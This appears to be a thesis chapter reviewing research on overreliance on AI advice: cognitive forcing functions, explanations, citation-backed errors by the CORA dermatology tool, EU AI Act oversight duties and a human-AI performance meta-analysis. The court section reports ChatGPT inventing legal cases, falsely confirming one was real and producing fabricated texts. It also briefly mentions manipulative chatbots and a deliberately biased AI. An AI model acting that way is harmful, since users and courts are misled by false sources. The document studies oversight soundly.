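A cognitive forcing function is a step in a task that makes people think at the moment they decide. Doctors use some, such as checklists or a pause in which they have to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

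Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs asked for the participant's own answer first, made the participant wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if the participant clicked a button. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
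|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best full choice (ingredient and replacement) | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong full choice | not applicable | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter when people chose an ingredient, from 64% to 48%. On the full choice, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. People without AI still did much better on these questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the loss in performance caused by the wrong suggestions.

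It also didn't make people better at the task overall. Participants made the best full choice 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it, compared with 17% for people who had no AI. The likely reason is that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, it lowered their success at finding the ingredient by about 5 points on the questions the AI got right. Those were three-quarters of the questions, so the loss offset most of the 19-point gain on the rest.

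The paper is well known for reporting that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted them a little less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were a little less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The clearer result is that individuals who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

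Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best full choices from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). Forcing may therefore help most people notice that the AI is wrong, but help fewer of them work out what to do instead.

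### Friction with chatbots

Later experiments have had more mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Chatbots also produce drafts and plans, which people can't accept or reject as simply as an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied writing tools that list the steps they will take and then produce a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. A control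 group did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the what-if question more helpful. A company that chose between the two prompts by asking its users would have picked the less effective one, much as OpenAI did when it chose a version of GPT-4o by A/B test.

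People don't always dislike having to decide before they see an AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 98% of the clinicians who had to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis said they enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of those who saw the analysis first. Deciding first added an average of about a minute per case to a task that took ten or eleven minutes, and the difference was not significant. The clinicians were study volunteers, though, and an extra minute per patient would matter more in a crowded clinic.

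Six of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the patient's details without their own diagnosis. A third of the 43 never discussed the case with the AI after the required steps, compared with 11% of those who saw its analysis first. All of those who skipped the discussion still changed some answers after reading the AI's analysis, so forming an opinion first did not guarantee that clinicians would argue for it.

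It is also unclear whether friction works because it makes people think or only because it delays them. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. One group got access to a chatbot only after engaging with the task, while another got access after a comparable wait, whether or not they had engaged. The difference matters to designers because a countdown is easy to build, but people can wait it out without thinking about the task.

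### When explanations help

When a chatbot explains an answer, people often take the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is good. They could instead check whether the reasons make sense, which seems to involve none of this friction.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

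*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with language models. In its experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources or gave an explanation that contradicted itself. Self-contradiction is hard to turn into a safeguard, because a better model contradicts itself less often, even when it is wrong.

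Physicians respond similarly. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. In another study it describes, a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

*AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A completed sudoku, for example, can be checked in a minute even if it would have taken an hour to fill in. A chatbot's explanation of why a chest pain is harmless is much harder to check, because the reader can follow every sentence and still be unable to tell whether a cardiologist would agree. Most of the questions people bring to a chatbot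 because they lack the knowledge to answer them are similarly hard to check.

An explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three easily confused qualities: whether an explanation is plausible to a reader, whether it helps the reader do something, and whether it is faithful to the model's computation. An explanation can be fluent and persuasive but unfaithful, and a reader who checks its logic then learns little about how the model reached its answer.

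The thesis includes the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, which compared three versions of the AI's output. One explained the verdict, another explained why the AI was more or less certain, and the third gave only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
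| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every piece of evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Neither type of explanation significantly changed how often people relied on the AI. The small differences between the versions went in the same direction whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong, as expected from the earlier experiments. Explanations had a much larger effect on checking. Over four-fifths of people without an explanation read all the evidence, compared with only a little over half of those with one. Many seem to have used the explanation as a summary instead of reading all the evidence.

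This did no measurable harm in the experiment, perhaps because the evidence was one click away on the same page and nearly everyone read some of it. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues describe, sources appeared as links to other websites, and people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Listing sources still reduced overreliance in that study. Warren and colleagues suspect that this was mostly due to the names of reputable websites, since the researchers had vetted every source in advance. If so, a chatbot that attached respectable-looking links to a wrong answer would gain the same credibility.

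### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when dermatologists do read an AI tool's sources. The researchers built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

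The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues used Schemmer's two ratios to examine the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
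| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk specific to systems that cite sources, because a citation that seems relevant can make a wrong answer look proven.

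The result is an association based on a few dozen decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the sources themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously.

The title's emphasis on false reliance also obscures the more common mistake, which was rejecting right advice. By the counts in the table, physicians did this 61 times, and accepted wrong advice over their own right answer 17 times. In the 75 disagreements where they saw no support for CORA's advice in the sources, CORA was right 50 times, but they followed it only 19 times. By rejecting its advice in the other 56, they avoided 23 errors and missed 33 corrections. Overall, ignoring CORA reduced their accuracy more than believing it did, though an accepted error may harm a patient more than a missed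 correction.

### A legal duty to allow for automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among statutes in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or serve as safety components of regulated products. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

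These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 mostly does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations, including requests for marriage advice.

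Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias can achieve much. The Act places this duty mainly on the supplier, who can explain the bias in a manual or on the screen. But the bias also depends on factors the supplier doesn't control, namely where and how people use the system, including their workload and available time. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can't observe whether an official was alert when approving a recommendation. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should draw on research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and users to account.

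Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can do harm, because human approval makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who used it. He proposes instead that agencies be required to show in advance that their form of oversight works.

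In the simulator experiments, awareness of automation bias helped slightly more than these critics suggest. Skitka's students made about a third fewer commission errors after learning about the bias, but no fewer omission errors. A law that made users this aware would help somewhat but leave most of the problem in place.

One part of Article 14 requires an action that an inspector can verify. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it (with some exceptions for policing and border control). Whether this helps depends on how independently the two people work. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a screen, made about as many errors as students who flew alone. Two people who examine a match independently may do better, but the second will be tempted to assume that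 the first has looked properly.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a natural test of a duty to check, because lawyers already have one. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. The check is also easy compared with most of those discussed here, since a lawyer with access to a legal database can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can punish the lawyer who makes them.

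In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited decisions that it had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The case received worldwide publicity, but others followed. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 decisions about invented material. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, the judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't deterring lawyers, and instead removed three lawyers from the case.

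The database can't show whether sanctions reduce the rate of such errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and that number has surely grown. It includes only the invented citations that somebody caught. Many entries also concern people who represented themselves and may not have known that chatbots invent cases. But lawyers still file citations they never looked up, even though they have a professional duty to check them, checking is easy, and they face real penalties. A duty to oversee an AI system will probably achieve less when the system's errors are harder to see and nobody else is ready to challenge them.

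Judges have also asked lawyers to certify that a person has checked any text written by AI. Skitka tried a similar reminder, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the students' screen, and it had no measurable effect. A filing system that automatically looked up each citation and rejected any it couldn't find would not depend on anyone's vigilance. But it would miss real cases that a chatbot cites for something the court never said.

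### People with AI against the better of the two alone

All these measures assume that a person who checks an AI's output will improve on it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better by itself. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone outperformed people, adding people made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

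In one of the experiments, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be good at judging when to believe the AI, while those who are barely better than chance overrule it almost at random. Forcing them to think harder would not give them the knowledge they lack.

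Combining people with AI reduced performance most clearly in tasks that required a decision. Tasks that required people to create something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain on average, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons. Performance did not differ significantly when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence, which agrees with most of the individual experiments.

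Comparing a person who uses an AI with whichever of the two does better alone sets a demanding standard, and not always the relevant one. No hospital would let an AI treat patients by itself because it scored four points higher on written cases. A person may also prevent a rare disaster that would hardly affect the average result, and someone has to be accountable for the decision.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots. Later trials with physicians mostly fit the same pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians with the AI's help scored slightly below the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

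The dermatologists' results imply a clearer loss, since the published counts show that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the physicians who had read its answers and sources. The physicians' knowledge was still useful, because in 48 of the 736 decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 94% of the time.
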